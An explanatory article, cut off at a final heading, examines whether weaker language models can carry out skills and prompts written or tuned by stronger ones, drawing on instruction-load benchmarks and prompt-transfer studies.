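# Can a weaker AI model follow instructions written by a stronger one?

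## Stronger and weaker models, and the guidance that passes between them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. That input, called the prompt, can be a question, a document, a page of instructions, or a combination of these. Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token.

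Models differ a great deal in ability and price, and many organisations now use more than one on the same job. A capable model works out how to do a task and writes down the method. A cheaper, less capable model then carries it out, perhaps thousands of times. The written method sometimes raises the cheaper model's score, but it can also make the model do worse than it would with no help.

The strong model is whichever of two models scores higher on a given task, and the other is the weak model, so the same model may be strong at spreadsheets and weak at translation. Guidance is any text that one model gives another to act on, such as a prompt, notes, a plan or an unfinished piece of reasoning. The author model writes the guidance, and the executor must carry it out.

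### Agents and skills

An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents in a workshop as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model writes a request, for example to open a spreadsheet or run some code. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and so on until the job is finished. The record of one such run is called a trajectory, which *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sequence of thoughts, tool calls and observations. Two agents can get the same score in quite different ways, and only their trajectories will show the difference.

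Much of the guidance that agents read now comes as skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares building a skill to "putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire". A skill is a folder with a main file that contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts (small programs that the agent can run). Under Agent Skills, the open standard that grew out of Anthropic's format, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At start-up it reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the full instructions. It then follows them, opening other files or running scripts as needed.

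Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. The main file points to a separate file on filling in forms, which the agent opens only when the task involves a form. The folder also includes a script that extracts a document's form fields, and the agent can run it without reading the script or the PDF.

This design requires the agent to judge from a brief description whether a skill applies, and later whether an extra file is worth opening, so a weak agent may go wrong before it has read any of the instructions. One stated benefit of the standard is that people can build a skill once and use it in any compatible agent. But this compatibility concerns the file format and doesn't ensure that an agent's model can do the work the instructions describe.

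### Why a strong model would write for a weak one

The most obvious reason is cost. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale. Its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, cost $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember. Willison pointed out that this is an 80-fold difference.

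Suppose a task takes 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. At those prices, the task costs 36 cents with the strong model and just under half a cent with the weak one. Having the strong model write a skill of 5,000 tokens adds a one-time cost of 20 cents, plus a twentieth of a cent each time the weak model reads it. On these figures, using the weak model with the skill is cheaper from the first task, provided the weak model gets the task right. The true cost of writing the skill is likely to be higher, because a strong model that works through practice tasks first uses tokens on those too.

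Real savings are usually less clear-cut. Willison warns against comparing prices per token, since models that reason at length before answering may use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. He reproduces a chart from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts Claude Haiku 5.5 at about 4 cents a task on its low reasoning setting and about 25 cents on a much higher one. Willison (2026) also reports in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that the model's prices rise fivefold for prompts beyond 100,000 tokens, which is a reason to limit the amount of guidance.

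Speed matters too. When Willison asked Gemini 4 Carbon and the smaller Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the same drawing at the highest thinking setting, Carbon took 4 minutes 11 seconds and Hydrogen took 19 seconds, though Hydrogen's picture was much plainer. Google sells Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model, partly as the "high-efficiency execution engine" for workflows in which the larger Carbon and Argon models handle design and difficult bugs. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes a similar role for Muse Ember, which includes tool calls, coding subtasks, routing, extraction and parsing long documents, which it calls "the work agents repeat all day".

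Some weak models also run where strong ones cannot. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes a family of models that anyone may download. The two smallest run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and compressed versions of the larger ones run on consumer graphics cards. A model on a phone with no connection cannot consult a stronger model when it gets stuck, but it can read a folder of instructions that a stronger model prepared in advance.

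Lan and colleagues note that people increasingly write and test skills on the most capable models and then share them, but cost and limited resources often restrict real deployments to weaker agents. An organisation limited to a weaker agent would rather reuse existing skills than discard them or retrain its model.

### Reading guidance and training on outputs

A strong model can also help a weak one through training. In distillation, developers collect the strong model's answers, or its whole trajectories, and adjust the weak model's weights until it produces similar text. Guidance at run time doesn't change the weights, so it affects the weak model only while it is in the prompt.

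People who rent a model often cannot change its weights, but they can change what it reads. They can find and correct a faulty line in a skill the same day, which nobody can do with a faulty weight. Lan and colleagues add that further training is expensive in specialised domains and can harm a model's general capability. However, the executor must read and interpret written guidance again for every task, which takes extra compute.

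Guidance can also add less. A prompt can supply facts, a sequence of steps or a warning about a common mistake, but the executor must act on these with the abilities it already has. Scripts are a partial exception, because an agent that could not write a program to extract form fields may still be able to run one.

Lan and colleagues describe their method, which rewrites a skill without changing the weak model, as a form of "training-free distillation". The phrase describes the aim fairly, since both this method and conventional distillation let the weak model use something the strong model does well. But evidence from conventional distillation does not automatically apply to written instructions, because a small model may learn well from a large model's outputs during training and still be poor at following the large model's instructions.

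### Measuring help and harm

The capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same task when each works alone. The executor's score with no guidance is the unguided baseline, and help or harm means movement up or down from there. To compare results across tasks, it is useful to express that movement as a share of the gap:

gap recovered = (guided score − unguided score) ÷ (strong model's score − unguided score)

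If the weak model scores 40 alone and the strong model scores 70, the capability gap is 30 points. Guidance that lifts the weak model to 55 recovers 15 of those 30 points, a value of one half. Guidance that drops it to 35 gives −5 ÷ 30, or minus one sixth. A value of 1 means the weak model has matched the strong model's solo score. Values above 1 are possible, for instance if the strong model learned something from trial and error that it did not know when its solo score was measured.

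Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as "performance gap recovered", for experiments in which a weak model supervises the training of a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their formula. The numerator is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, minus the weak model's score. The denominator is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, minus the weak model's score. The arithmetic is the same as above, but the score that changes in their experiments is the strong model's, whereas run-time guidance changes the weak model's.

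The ratio can mislead when the gap is small. If the two models start only 2 points apart, a 1-point gain recovers half the gap but may well be chance. The ratio also depends on the choice of ceiling. If the strong model scores 80 when given the same skill, a weak model at 55 has recovered half of the gap between the models' solo scores but only three eighths of the distance from its own solo score to 80.

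The choice of starting point also affects how large a gain appears. Suppose an unsuitable skill lowers the weak model's score from 40 to 35, and a repaired version raises it to 45. The repaired skill gains 10 points over the original skill but only 5 over no skill at all, which is one sixth of the gap. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the larger one will overestimate the skill.

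An average can also hide how many tasks the guidance helped and how many it hurt. If the number of tasks solved out of 100 falls from 40 to 35, the guidance might have spoiled five tasks and changed nothing else. It might equally have spoiled twenty and rescued fifteen, in which case most of it may be worth keeping.

### Four ways in which following can fail

Guidance can be accurate and still not help an executor. There are four possible reasons, though they overlap and there may be others. This division is a reading aid, not an established theory.

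The guidance may contain more instructions than the weaker model can follow at once, even if each is easy. A new waiter given forty easy rules may fold every napkin correctly but stop asking customers about allergies. The number of separate instructions a model must obey in one answer is its instruction load. A stronger model that can follow forty rules at once has little reason to write only ten.

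The author may also leave out a necessary step. Suppose a grandmother's recipe for white sauce reads "add the milk to the butter and flour". She adds the milk slowly and whisks the whole time, but she never thought to write that down, so her grandson pours it all in and gets lumps. Lan and colleagues suspect that a strong agent similarly inspects its materials and verifies its result even though the skill mentions neither step, while a weak agent with the same skill omits both. The remedy is to spell out the steps in more detail while keeping the underlying advice the same. This tends to mean more instructions, so it may bring back the waiter's problem.

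More detailed instructions don't help when a model cannot perform a step, such as doing a long calculation or reading a certain chart reliably. *WikiSkill* (2026) makes the general point that the usefulness of a skill taken from another model depends on whether the model reading it can carry it out. A writer who knows about the problem can supply a script for that step or route it to a stronger model.

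Finally, advice may lead an executor to abandon a method that worked for one that it handles less well or that does not suit the case. Similarly, a commuter who usually takes back roads may follow a navigation app onto the main road and arrive late because of traffic, even though the main road is a sensible recommendation for most drivers. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) includes among the causes of failure skills that agents invoke in the wrong context or follow too rigidly.

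When an executor falls below its unguided baseline, the most direct explanation is displacement, meaning that the guidance has drawn it away from something it would have got right. A missing or impossible step lowers the score only if the guidance also has this effect. A long list of rules can do similar damage by crowding out the task itself. An experimenter cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened. Shortening the list, spelling out the step, replacing it with an easier one, and examining the tasks that the executor used to pass and now fails would each test a different explanation.

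The everyday cases are also easier than the real one, because the grandson can telephone his grandmother to ask what she meant. An executor working from a finished skill usually can't ask its author.

### The opposite direction, and the word "teacher"

The idea of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker system trains, directs or checks a stronger one, comes from AI safety. Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate their behaviour, which works as long as those people can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than human reviewers could reliably judge. To study the problem in advance, they put a weak model in the human's place and trained a strong model on its labels. They reasoned that the supervisor might only need to elicit capabilities the strong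 model already had, not teach it new ones. A weak model following a strong model's instructions has nearly the opposite problem, because the instructions may be excellent but the weak model may be unable to carry them out. Legibility, or how easily a weaker reader can follow and check a piece of work, matters in both directions.

Many researchers use "teacher" for the model that provides the guidance or the training labels, whichever of the two models is stronger. The teacher is the stronger model in Lan and colleagues' work, but it is much less capable than the student in Burns and colleagues' work. A student outperforming its teacher is therefore a modest result if the student was already the stronger model and a startling one if it was the weaker, so readers need to check which model scored higher when each worked alone.

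## How many instructions a model can follow at once

Guidance can overwhelm a weaker model by containing more instructions than it can obey in one answer. Suppose a model obeys each instruction with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it obeys all n instructions is then pⁿ. With 10 instructions, a model that is 99% reliable on each one obeys them all in about 90% of its answers, and a model that is 95% reliable does so in about 60%. With 80 instructions, those figures fall to about 45% and 2%.

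The two models differ by only 4 points on single instructions, obeying an average of 79 and 76 out of 80, but by 43 points in the share of answers that follow all 80 instructions. The result therefore depends heavily on what the experimenter counts. The share of instructions obeyed is the better measure when a small omission does little harm, as in a report that lacks one of its keywords. The share of perfect answers matters more when a single error spoils the result, as in a form that a computer rejects if any field is wrong.

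### Why the formula is only approximate

Instructions differ too much in difficulty for a single value of p to describe them all. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time. It always included a title and avoided commas when told to, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. Multiplying its success rates gives 37% for the three hardest instructions and 100% for the three easiest.

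Models also become less reliable as they are given more instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each. There were 36 types of rule, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last, and a program checked every answer. Across all the models, answers obeyed about 71% of rules when there was one rule per task, and each further rule cut that share to about 92% of its previous level. With eight rules, the share was 41%, and only 5.7% of answers obeyed all eight.

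That 5.7% is low, but it is well above the less than 0.1% that the formula predicts from a reliability of 41%. Averaging over models that differ in reliability can produce such a gap. If half the models obeyed each rule 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the average would be 50%, for which the formula gives 0.4% with eight rules. The true figure would be 22%, nearly all of it from the better models. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were close to independent. The main exceptions were rules that depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that involves the sentence count.

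Vasileva had excluded combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy, but Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, kept them because real prompts contain them. They drew lists of up to 20 rules from a pool of 22 and also tested all 231 possible pairs, 15 of which were logically impossible. For example, an answer in JSON, a strict data format, cannot also contain ordinary section headings. In roughly a tenth of the remaining pairs, models failed much more often than their results on each rule alone would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points or included a section listing its assumptions when given either rule alone, but it never did both when given the two together, possibly because it wrote the assumptions as extra bullets. An author who adds a harmless-looking rule can therefore cause the executor to break one it had been following.

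### Long lists of keywords

A test called IFScale gave models the most instructions at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. Each word was a separate instruction of the form "include the exact word". Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included only 68% of the words when the list had 500.

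Scores declined in three ways. The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored almost perfectly up to 150 words or more, and then their scores fell more steeply. Models such as GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout and similar models lost accuracy quickly and then levelled off at around 7 to 15%. The table gives the percentage of words that five of the models included.

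| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 93.2 | 80.0 | 44.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 65.6 | 41.8 | 18.3 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included roughly the same number of words however long the list was. It used 39 of 50, about 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500, so its percentages fell sharply only because the lists grew. It also took between 9 and 12 seconds throughout, which suggests that its reports grew little as the list did. With longer lists, whoever wrote the instructions had less control over which 40 or so the model followed.

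Putting the most important instructions first helps to some extent. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models were more likely to include words from early in the list, and that this effect was strongest with around 150 to 200 required words. Beyond about 300, position mattered less and errors were spread more evenly. Overloaded models also tended to leave out a required word rather than use a close variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

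These scores are now out of date for the strongest models. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in May 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, 2026). Some newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 still included 99%. Arize tested no small models, so its results don't show how much the models most likely to serve as executors have improved.

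Arize concludes that developers can now put very long, detailed instructions in a single skill file and trust the model to follow them, though it concedes that keywords are only a proxy. Vasileva's results are a reason for caution, because GPT-5.5, which handled 5,000 keywords, gave a perfect answer less than half the time once it had seven mixed rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at three. These rules were harder to follow than keywords. A model can include a required word once and move on, but it has to keep to a word count until the last sentence. Compliance with rules that needed this kind of sustained tracking fell fastest as the list grew. The stricter scoring cannot explain the results, because a model that is 99% reliable on each of seven rules would give a perfect answer 93% of the time.

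### Perfect answers with up to 160 rules

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested longer lists by having five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present and covered the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest told the model to use or avoid particular words. The table shows the percentage of answers that broke no rule, each based on 160 answers.

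| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

With 80 rules, only 4 of 800 answers were perfect, and with 120 or 160 rules none were. If Claude Sonnet 5 had stayed as reliable as it was with 10 rules, the formula would give 77% perfect answers with 40 rules and 60% with 80. Eliav considers the added rules, which are about individual words, easier than most of the five fixed ones, so harder rules do not explain the shortfall. A fixed word count may have contributed, since it leaves less room as more words are required.

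Eliav also wrote each list in four formats: plain text, flowing prose, a table, and markdown, which marks headings and bullet points with simple symbols. No format prevented the collapse or was reliably best, but the choice could matter for a particular model. With 40 rules, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash obeyed was 18 percentage points lower in prose than in plain text. With 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the user's message changed the share obeyed by up to 9 percentage points, but the better position differed from model to model. Eliav recommends that developers redesign a prompt at roughly 40 rules, for instance by splitting the job into several turns or adding a checking step, but did not test either remedy.

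### A unit for instruction load

The rules in these tests differ in difficulty, so the number of rules a model can follow in one test can't be compared directly with the number in another. Kutomanov (2026) tried to create a standard unit in *Instruction Capacity*. The model receives a text of random words and a list of replacement rules, such as "replace river with candle", and must copy out the text with every replacement made. Because the words are random, context doesn't help the model. Each rule has exactly one correct result wherever it applies, so a program can check every replacement. Kutomanov prefers this to using another model as a judge, noting that in Harada and colleagues' test a judge model passed 66% of answers to ten-instruction prompts while a program passed 21%.

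A model's instruction capacity is the largest number of rules it can be given while still making a chosen share of word replacements correctly. Kutomanov estimated a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, based on more than 640,000 replacements by GPT-4o mini. The estimate fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The 95% applies to each replacement, so a model making 38 independent replacements at that rate would get them all right only about 14% of the time.

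The original scoring missed an important kind of error, a small-scale case of displacement in which the model changed words that no rule covered. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the answers that had kept their line structure and found that these wrong changes were more common than failed replacements. In 95% of them, the model had put in a word from one of the rules. In two thirds of the answers with such changes, the model had also made every replacement it was supposed to make, so a test that scored only whether it obeyed its rules would count those answers as perfect.

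In response, Kutomanov's *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) scored three problems separately: losing one's place in the text, making a replacement wrongly and changing a word that no rule covered. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA had instruction capacities between 10 and 36 rules. These figures are not comparable with the earlier estimate for GPT-4o mini, because the scoring is different and the threshold is 50% correct instead of 95%. The models ranked differently on fatigue, the decline in performance over a long text, so instruction capacity alone does not determine which model copes best with a heavy task.

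### Whether stronger models hold more instructions

Other tests give clearer evidence that more capable models can usually follow more instructions at once. When given 100 keywords to include, GPT-4.1 included 95% of them and GPT-4o mini included 42%. In Vasileva's test, the share of perfect answers fell below half at two rules for GPT-5.2 and seven for GPT-5.5, and at three rules for Claude Opus 4.6 and six for Claude Opus 4.7.

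A larger or newer model doesn't always follow more instructions. Llama 3.1 405B is almost six times the size of Llama 3.1 70B, but both fell below half at two rules. In the 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 53% of 500 keywords, while the newer Claude Opus 4 included 45%. The gap between two models also depends on the task. Anand and Chattaraj found that with 20 rules and a request for advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 60% and GPT-5 mini 20%. When the request was for code, the two were almost level at about 44%. An author therefore cannot infer an executor's limit from its general reputation and would need to test the executor on the task at hand.

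### Number of instructions and length of text

A list of 80 instructions is also longer than a list of 10, so the extra text might cause the trouble. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of number, although it varied the number of items a model had to process, not the number of instructions. A typical task was to count the positive reviews in a list of film reviews. The study used only items that every model compared had judged correctly when shown them one at a time. All 16 models did worse as the list grew, and none was right more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items.

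The researchers then added irrelevant sentences to each item, which more than doubled the average length, but success rates hardly changed. In a wider comparison, success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with total length (−0.37), where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Among lists with the same number of items, length had no detectable effect.

The task magnifies small error rates, because one misjudged review usually makes the total wrong. At 99.9% reliability per item, the formula gives a 37% chance of judging all 1,000 correctly. Even so, if instructions behave like items, a writer gains little by trimming words while keeping every instruction, and adding a sentence of explanation does less harm than adding another rule. Length does matter eventually. In a separate experiment, Eliav found that models could retrieve facts almost perfectly from documents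 of up to about 64,000 tokens, and that clear losses first appeared at about 128,000. A skill of 5,000 tokens is far below that range.

### Better-written lists, and the missing author

The most direct remedy is to have a strong model reorganise the list. Anand and Chattaraj asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to group the rules by type, merge those that overlapped, state which rule took priority in a conflict and end with a reminder to check every item. It could not add or remove rules. Over lists of 8 to 20 rules, the new version raised the share that GPT-5 mini obeyed by 11 points and the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit. With 20 rules, GPT-5 mini rose from 20% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63% with the original list, so the rewrite closed 28% of the gap between the two models. Padding the list or only sorting it had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini, which suggests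 that the rewording itself helped.

Other remedies helped less. Vasileva found that telling models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Allowing five attempts and accepting any perfect one raised the number of rules a model could handle by only one or two. This method also requires a way to recognise a perfect answer.

Apart from that rewrite, no strong model wrote any of the instructions in these experiments. The researchers devised the rules and mostly combined them at random, so the results measure how many rules an executor can follow at once, not whether a strong model would give it too many. Most real guidance is different. It can be easier to follow, because the instructions in a skill often apply at different stages and an agent may never have to obey all of them in one answer. But mistakes can also do more damage, since one missed step in a procedure can ruin every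 step after it, whereas a model that misses one keyword can still include the other 499. To find out whether strong models overload weak executors, researchers need to test guidance written for real tasks, such as a prompt moved to a smaller model or one skill written at several levels of detail.

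## Prompts tuned on one model and run on another

Moving a finished prompt to a cheaper model is one of the simplest ways to hand a strong model's guidance to a weak one. Many such prompts now come from automatic prompt optimization, in which software searches for the wording that gets the best score from one particular model. The search usually works like this:

1. An engineer supplies a plain starting prompt and some practice questions with known answers.
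2. An author model proposes several new wordings, often after seeing questions that the executor got wrong.
3. The software runs each wording on the executor and scores the results.
4. It keeps the best wording and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The search favours any wording that raises the executor's score, including wording that happens to suit its habits and no other model's. A tuned prompt may therefore lose value on any new model, weaker or stronger, which is a problem of mismatch. A strong-to-weak effect would be an extra loss that appears only when the new model is weaker. Comparing losses in both directions helps to tell them apart, where

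transfer loss = executor's score with the prompt tuned on it − its score with a prompt tuned on another model

### A search that uses probabilities

*PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores a prompt without having the executor write any answers. It computes a loss, −log P(correct answer), from the probability that the executor assigns to the correct answer. The loss falls as that probability rises, from 0.69 at 50% to 0.22 at 80%, so lower is better.

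In each round, the software picks the three practice questions with the highest loss, and the model writes four new prompts for each. The model also marks up to five removable parts of the current prompt. The software hides each part in turn and measures whether the loss rises or falls, so the model can tell which parts to keep. The best new prompt replaces the current one only if it has a lower loss, and the search stops after at most 20 rounds.

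One prompt search on multiple-choice mathematics questions started from "Let's think step by step", with a loss of 1.974. By round 19 the loss had fallen to 1.796, but the prompt now mentioned finding the curved surface area of a shape, which is relevant to only a few of the questions. A prompt may similarly pick up quirks of the model it was tuned on, and those quirks are harder to spot than an irrelevant topic.

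### Five models and five prompts

Zhao and colleagues tuned a prompt on each of five models, then ran every prompt on every model. The task, Navigate, has 250 yes-or-no questions about whether a series of movements returns a walker to the starting point, so guessing gets about half right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the result for each model's own prompt in bold.

| Executor | Qwen 0.5B's prompt | DeepSeek 1.5B's | Llama 8B's | Qwen 14B's | Qwen 32B's |
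|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | **58.0** | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | **77.2** | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | **80.0** | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | **96.0** | 95.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | **98.0** |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that prompts tuned on large models often do worse on small ones, which "may struggle with complex or verbose instructions". DeepSeek 1.5B fits this description, losing 7 points with Llama 8B's prompt, 13 with Qwen 14B's and 19 with Qwen 32B's. But Llama 8B gained 5 to 6 points from the two larger models' prompts, and its score rose steadily with the size of the model that supplied the prompt. Qwen 0.5B did equally well with its own prompt and the 32B model's, but its scores were so close to guessing that they are weak evidence about any of the prompts.

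The results in the other direction weaken the conclusion further. DeepSeek 1.5B lost 16 points with the prompt from Qwen 0.5B, a smaller and weaker model. The table's ten transfers from a larger model to a smaller one lost an average of 4.9 points, and its ten from a smaller model to a larger one lost an average of 4.6. Moving the prompt to the smaller model caused the greater loss in five of the ten pairs of models and the lesser loss in the other five.

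However, the weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of prompt. Across the five prompts, scores varied by 3 points for Qwen 32B, 6 for Qwen 14B, 15 for Llama 8B and 19 for DeepSeek 1.5B. A poorly matched prompt therefore tends to lower a weaker model's score more, but such a prompt can come from a model of any size.

The table has no column for a plain, untuned prompt, so it can't show whether any transferred prompt made a model do worse than it would with one. A separate test gives a hint for one model, Qwen 14B, which scored 90.8% with "Let's think step by step" and one worked example, almost the same as its 91.2% with Qwen 0.5B's prompt.

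### What the prompts contained

Qwen 0.5B's prompt is barely about the task. It proposes improvements to a navigation system, such as changing routes in bad weather, and never mentions returning to the start. Qwen 32B still answered 97.2% of the questions correctly with it, presumably by ignoring it. DeepSeek 1.5B's prompt, about 70 words long, is relevant but leaves out turns and forward movement. It tells the model to count steps right as positive and steps left as negative and check that they add up to zero. Both large Qwen models scored 94.8% with it.

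Length doesn't seem to be the main problem. Llama 8B's prompt is about 80 words long, nearly as short as DeepSeek 1.5B's own, but DeepSeek 1.5B lost 7 points with it. Qwen 14B's prompt is about 210 words long, with numbered headings and nested points, and Llama 8B did better with it than with its own.

Zhao and colleagues did not isolate the effect of prompt length, because the prompts also differed in the method they described, the number of separate instructions and whether they included a request for step-by-step reasoning. A direct test would be to shorten the Qwen 14B prompt without changing its content and run both versions on the small models.

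### Separating the author from the executor

The table is also hard to interpret because each source model wrote its own prompt and the software scored that prompt by running it on the same model. Qwen 0.5B's prompt may have worked poorly on other models because a weak model wrote it or because the search fitted it to a weak model's quirks. Zhao and colleagues also gave small models simpler instructions for rewriting prompts, so the prompts differed in how they were produced as well as in which model wrote them.

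If strong models write in a way that weak models can't follow, the engineer needs a different author or a different style. But if the problem comes from scoring the prompt on a strong model, the engineer can keep the same author and only needs to score its prompts on the weak model.

A chess test comes closer to separating the two. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eight executors with six search methods. When a method needed a model to propose new wording, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move" and used 559 practice puzzles. The researchers then tested the tuned prompts on another 559 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move.

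Gemini 3.5 Flash, the prompt author, solved 55% of the puzzles itself, while the eight executors solved between 6% and 32%. Only four executors improved significantly, even when the prompt search was tuned to each one. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from 26.3% to 33.9%, closing about a quarter of its gap to the author. The other three gained about 2 points each, or 4% of the gap. Most of Flash Lite's gain did not depend on the author's wording, since adding only solved puzzles to the prompt raised its score to 33.2%.

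Lesort and colleagues then took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it on the seven others. They left out the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a source because its best prompt was the original one. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the new model's average score above its baseline, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. These counts include very small changes, since one puzzle is worth 0.18 points. Keeping the author fixed also controlled only part of the prompts' content, because some prompts contained worked examples that the software had picked from the practice puzzles.

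The two prompts that Lesort and colleagues single out suggest that it matters whether a prompt moves to a stronger or a weaker model. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, the second-weakest executor, helped all seven other models. It lifted DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any search on that model had achieved. The prompt tuned on Flash Lite hurt five of the seven others. Only two of those seven had higher baselines than Flash Lite, so at least three of the five it hurt were weaker.

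But two prompts are too few to establish a pattern. Judged by baseline score, 22 of the 49 transfers went from a stronger executor to a weaker one and 27 went the other way, but Lesort and colleagues do not report separate totals for the two groups.

### The older claim that prompts travel upwards

Lesort and colleagues treat it as known that prompts tuned on small models work on larger ones, while prompts tuned on large models perform worse on smaller ones. They credit Jiang and colleagues (2020) with showing that tuned prompts can transfer at all, and RLPrompt (2022), which searches for prompts by reinforcement learning, with showing the difference between directions. They also cite GEPA (2026), another search method, for cases in which a prompt tuned on a small model beat prompts tuned directly on the larger one. They see this pattern in only a few of their own chess results. The evidence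 that prompts lose performance on smaller models therefore comes largely from 2022, when models were much worse at following ordinary written instructions.

A plausible reason for such a pattern is that a prompt tuned on a strong model can score well without spelling out steps the model would take anyway, so it may omit steps that a weaker model needs to be told. A prompt that works on a weak model has to include those steps, and the extra explanation usually doesn't hurt a strong model's performance.

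*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) provides some evidence for this by measuring how much of a prompt each model could do without. The models had to turn requests for Python functions into logical expressions, using a prompt that included a worked example of 1,749 characters. The study's software removed pieces of the example and kept each cut only if the model still gave the same output for two test inquiries. On average, it could remove 86% of the text for Llama 3.3 70B and 79% for Qwen 2.5 72B, but only 52% for Llama 3.1 8B.

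Model size again did not reliably predict how much cutting a model could tolerate. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, tolerated smaller cuts than either the 8-billion or the 9-billion model. Alfageeh and colleagues also found that some models could use the shortened examples produced by most other models, however severe the cuts. Their explanation for failed transfers would be that the prompt gives a weak model too little information, which is nearly the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

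### Close relatives that react differently

If mismatch is a general problem, it should also appear between models of similar ability. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of transfers that suggests it does. They used GEPA to tune a prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then gave every model the other ten prompts. The task was to decide whether one text implies a second, contradicts it or does neither.

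Across the 110 transfers, accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with the original, untuned prompt, or about 6 questions in 400. Most transfers had little effect or did slight harm. On average, models gave the same answer as before to 90% of the questions. The main exception was Qwen 0.5B with the prompt tuned on Llama 4 Maverick, where only 54% of answers stayed the same. That transfer went from a strong model to a very weak one, but Qwen 0.5B was an outlier throughout the study. Chlenski and colleagues found that swapping the source and the recipient changed the result, but did not report whether losses were larger when prompts went from a stronger model to a weaker one.

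A second experiment used ten prompts from a single search aimed at GPT-4.1 and measured each model's confidence in its answers. Under the original prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely, and the confidence of one accounted for 84% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers switched both models to the same new prompt, the change in one model's confidence accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the other's change. Noise probably explains some of this weak relationship, because the changes were small. Even so, two closely related models with similar answers can respond quite differently to the same rewording, so a prompt can suit one model better than another without any large gap in ability.

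### A skill moved to a smaller model

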